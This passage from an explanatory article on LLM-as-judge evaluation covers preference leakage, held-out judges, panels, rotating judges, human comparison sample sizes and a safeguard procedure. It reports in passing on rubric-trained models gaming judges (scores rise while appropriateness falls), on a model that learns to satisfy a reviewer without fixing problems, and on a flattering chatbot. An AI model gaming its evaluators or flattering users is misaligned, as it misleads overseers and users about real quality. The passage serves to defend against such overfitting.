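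These correlations describe errors on single questions, so they aren't estimates of the 0.6 in the worked example. That figure concerns taste, which is how much a judge overrates a whole candidate. Averaging over hundreds of questions leaves mainly the systematic errors, so two judges' tastes could be more alike than their errors on single questions suggest.

### Judges that favour a relative's students

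A judge can also be related to a candidate through the candidate's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

The leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The score averages this excess over the two judges, each rating its own student. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini.

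The score for GPT-4o and Llama was about zero, but it only compares the two judges with each other. If they had the same preferences, both would favour the same student and the score would still be zero, even though neither would be a good held-out judge for the other.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT and Gemini models.

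| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The judges were generally no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so a judge can favour a related model's student without recognising it. Much of the bias came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic features, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

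A team choosing a held-out judge therefore needs to know which family its own model belongs to and who or what wrote that model's training data. If the imagined support team's engineer had used a language model to write the 2,000 new examples, that language model and others in its family would be poor choices of judge for the final test.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it costs | How it fails |
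|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for development, another for the final report | Nothing from the chosen model, but some taste from the reported gain | One extra evaluation | The team consults the final judge too often, or both judges share a taste |
| A panel averaged at every step | Tastes that only some members have | One grading per member for every answer | The search learns what the whole panel likes |
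| A different judge in each round | Most of the build-up of any one judge's taste | A new score for the current best model each round | Tastes common to all the judges keep building up |
| People scoring a small sample at the end | Tastes that people don't share, from the reported gain | Readers' time | The sample is too small, or people like the same faults |

### Keeping a judge for the final report

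The most direct tests of held-out judges come from training rather than selection. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge marks answers against a list of criteria and the model trains on the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this kind of training for medical consultations. Coverage, the score that published work usually reports, rose by five points, but appropriateness, which the researchers measured with criteria they had kept out of training, fell by 28.

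The researchers also had two judges from other model families compare pairs of answers without seeing the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge also detected the decline but made it look smaller. This is good evidence that an unrelated judge can catch serious overfitting. It also shows that the reported damage depends heavily on the choice of judge.

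Choosing a checkpoint or prompt usually applies less optimization pressure than this kind of training. The closest tests of selection are the prompt searches by Elganayni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, in which most of the advantage remained under a different judge. Few published experiments seem to track both a held-out judge's scores and a measure of true quality through many rounds of selection.

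Combining several models can strengthen a final judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on each criterion, and uses this panel only for evaluation. Each model agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Requiring unanimity limits the effect of one lenient judge, but it doesn't help when all three overlook the same fault.

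A held-out judge loses its value if the team uses its scores to help choose a model. Suppose the team in the worked example starts choosing by the average of its two judges. The gain on fresh items, as scored by the second judge, rises from 4.27 points to 5.03, although quality rises only from 2.67 to 2.79. Both judges now show the same gain, so the team can no longer detect the effect of taste by comparing them.

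The same thing can happen even if no one puts the second judge's score into a formula. If the team checks candidates with the second judge every Friday and drops any that score poorly, the survivors will increasingly suit both judges.

### Averaging a panel

A panel of judges improves the choice of model as well as the reported score. Suppose five judges score every candidate, and the correlation between any two judges' tastes is 0.6. They grade the same items, so averaging their scores doesn't reduce sampling noise. In the worked example, the candidate chosen from 27 gains 2.88 points of quality, compared with 2.67 under a single judge, and the panel overrates it by 1.96 points instead of 2.67. Adding more such judges could never raise the quality gain above 2.94 points or reduce the overrating below 1.76.

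The contribution from the taste that all five judges share rises slightly, from 1.60 points to 1.73. Removing the judges' individual tastes strengthens selection for everything they agree on, including their common mistakes. A long search will therefore overfit to the panel, as it would to a single judge.

A panel may not beat its best member. A majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% accurate on three sets of questions, while the best single judge was 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% accurate. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. But a team would need human labels to find out which judge was best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a team that has none.

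Agreement within a panel can also give a team too much confidence. On the first of those sets, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one answer type's advantage was statistically significant when they treated every judge's vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each question once. A team with 400 questions and five judges should therefore calculate its margin of error from 400 results, not 2,000.

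### Taking judges in turn

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates judges within a single evaluation, assigning them to answers in a fixed cycle so that each grades an equal share. This costs no more than using one judge throughout. The five judges, which were also the five models under test, disagreed about which model was best on MT-Bench. In repeated trials with five gradings per question, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time. Cycling reduced this to 20%, compared with 33% for choosing a judge at random each time.

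The researchers acknowledge that their experiment couldn't reveal a bias shared by all five judges, because they took the panel's average as the correct ranking. When scores are used for selection, cycling through judges within an evaluation works like a panel with fewer judge calls. Every candidate faces the same mix of judges, so a search can overfit to that mix.

A team could instead use a different judge in each round of a search. Published tests of this seem to be scarce, but the earlier worked example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose the team again makes five variants of the current best model in each of ten rounds, and has five judges whose tastes have a correlation of 0.6.

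| Judges used | Quality gained | Shared taste gained | Individual taste gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge in every round | 15.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 for that judge |
| Five judges, two rounds each | 15.5 | 9.3 | 1.2 for each judge |
| Panel of five in every round | 16.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 for each judge |

Rotation prevents most of the build-up of individual judges' tastes but does nothing about the taste all five share. In this model it doesn't improve quality either, because each round still depends on one imperfect judge. The panel produces slightly larger quality gains but needs five times as many gradings.

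Rotation might help more against an unusual flaw in one judge. The keyword preamble in Wahi's contract system would not have raised the score from a judge that gave no credit for those terms. But the preamble could still stay in the prompt if the new judge ignored it, because selection removes a bad habit only when a later judge penalises it.

The team also has to score the current best model again whenever it changes judges. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini gave a set of Gemini answers 9.88, while GPT-5.2 gave the same answers 8.20. A team that compared scores from different judges could easily mistake a more lenient judge for a better model.

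### How many human comparisons a team needs

People are the obvious final check, but a small sample can confirm only a large improvement. Suppose one reader per question compares the new model's answer with the old model's, without knowing which is which, and always picks a winner. The table shows how many comparisons the team needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

| How often readers really prefer the new model | Comparisons needed |
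|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 800 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

If each comparison takes three minutes, 800 of them take 40 hours. A team can reduce this time by using the human labels to correct an LLM judge's bias and then relying partly on the judge. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can cut the number of labels by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, so in that case the team would still need at least 400 human comparisons.

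Small samples are more useful for finding faults than for measuring gains. If a new fault appears in 3% of replies, someone who reads 100 random replies has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That reader also has to recognise it as a fault, and colleagues have to take the warning seriously. OpenAI's checks failed at this stage in April 2025.

Human labels can also make automatic judges more useful. Li and colleagues used a separate set of labelled comparisons to adjust a judge's scores, which reduced a measure of its bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's prompt did not help. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 labelled examples to choose between ways of combining judges' votes. On each of eight new datasets, this led them to choose a plain majority vote, so a team may not need anything more complicated.

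### Tastes that people share with LLM judges

People's errors appear to overlap less than those of language models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine LLM judges. However, the study treated whatever most of 100 people chose as the correct answer, so an error that most people make would count as correct. These figures therefore can't measure how far people share a taste.

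People and LLM judges share some tastes. Goel and colleagues note that human annotators sometimes have the same biases towards long answers and answers in a particular position. The people whose preferences informed AlpacaEval liked longer answers, and ChatGPT's users initially liked a flattering model. In the worked example, if human readers' taste had a correlation of 0.3 with the judge's, the readers would report a gain of 3.47 points, which is still 0.80 too high.

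Readers who check specific things before grading a reply, such as the refund policy, are less likely to reward a confident mistake. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting content cited by AI search engines, recommends hiding which version is which, randomising their order, and having people check a sample from every part of the test. It also recommends keeping one measure that needs no judge, which for the support team could be the share of customers who contact the company again about the same problem.

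### Watching the gap between judges

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model every 20 steps during training. If their scores diverge, the model has probably learned something that only the training judge rewards. A judge that always scores two points too high wouldn't cause this, because a constant error doesn't change whether scores rise or fall.

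A widening gap between the two judges' scores can be a warning even if both are still rising. In the worked example, the held-out judge's gain on fresh items is at first 80% of the development judge's. In the long search, where quality stopped improving, it is only 64%. If selection added only taste, the figure would approach 60%, the correlation between the two judges' tastes. The falling percentage shows that taste makes up a growing share of the gain. A taste that both judges share equally would not widen the gap, so a steady gap doesn't prove that the model is improving.

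A team that acts on the gap is using the second judge for development, so it needs a third judge for the final report.

### A procedure for the support team

The imagined support team could combine these safeguards as follows.

1. Before the search starts, the team chooses a development judge, a monitoring judge and a final judge. It avoids relatives of its own model and of any model that wrote its training data. It also writes down the final judge's instructions, sets aside fresh questions, and decides how large a gain would justify a release.
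2. It logs every comparison, including the failures, with the candidates, judge, questions, scores and decision. Otherwise nobody can later work out how many candidates the winner had to beat.
3. It sets a limit on the number of candidates and rounds. In a single batch, scoring 40 candidates instead of 108 gives up only about 15% of the expected gain. The limit matters more in a long search, where taste can outpace quality. Wahi's system allows only three attempts to revise a rejected change, partly because a model that remembers earlier objections can learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of fixing the problem.
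4. When two scores are close, it keeps the simpler candidate, such as the shorter prompt or the smaller change to the current model. With 400 questions and forty checkpoints, that would have applied to any lead below about 0.23 points. Extra instructions and longer replies give a judge more to like without necessarily helping customers.
5. After every second or third round, the monitoring judge scores the current best model and the original one. The team stops to read replies if the development score has risen and the monitoring score hasn't, a warning rule that Wahi's system applies to its training and held-out cases. It also does so if the monitoring judge reports a shrinking share of the gain.
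6. Once the team has chosen a winner, the final judge scores it against the current assistant on the fresh questions. It also scores the winners of earlier rounds, to show when the judges began to disagree.
7. People who didn't work on the project compare a random sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and check the facts. The team decides the sample size from the smallest improvement it cares about.
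8. The team reports all of these results, along with the number of candidates it tried. If it changes the model because of them, it moves the final judge and the questions into development and chooses new ones for the next attempt.
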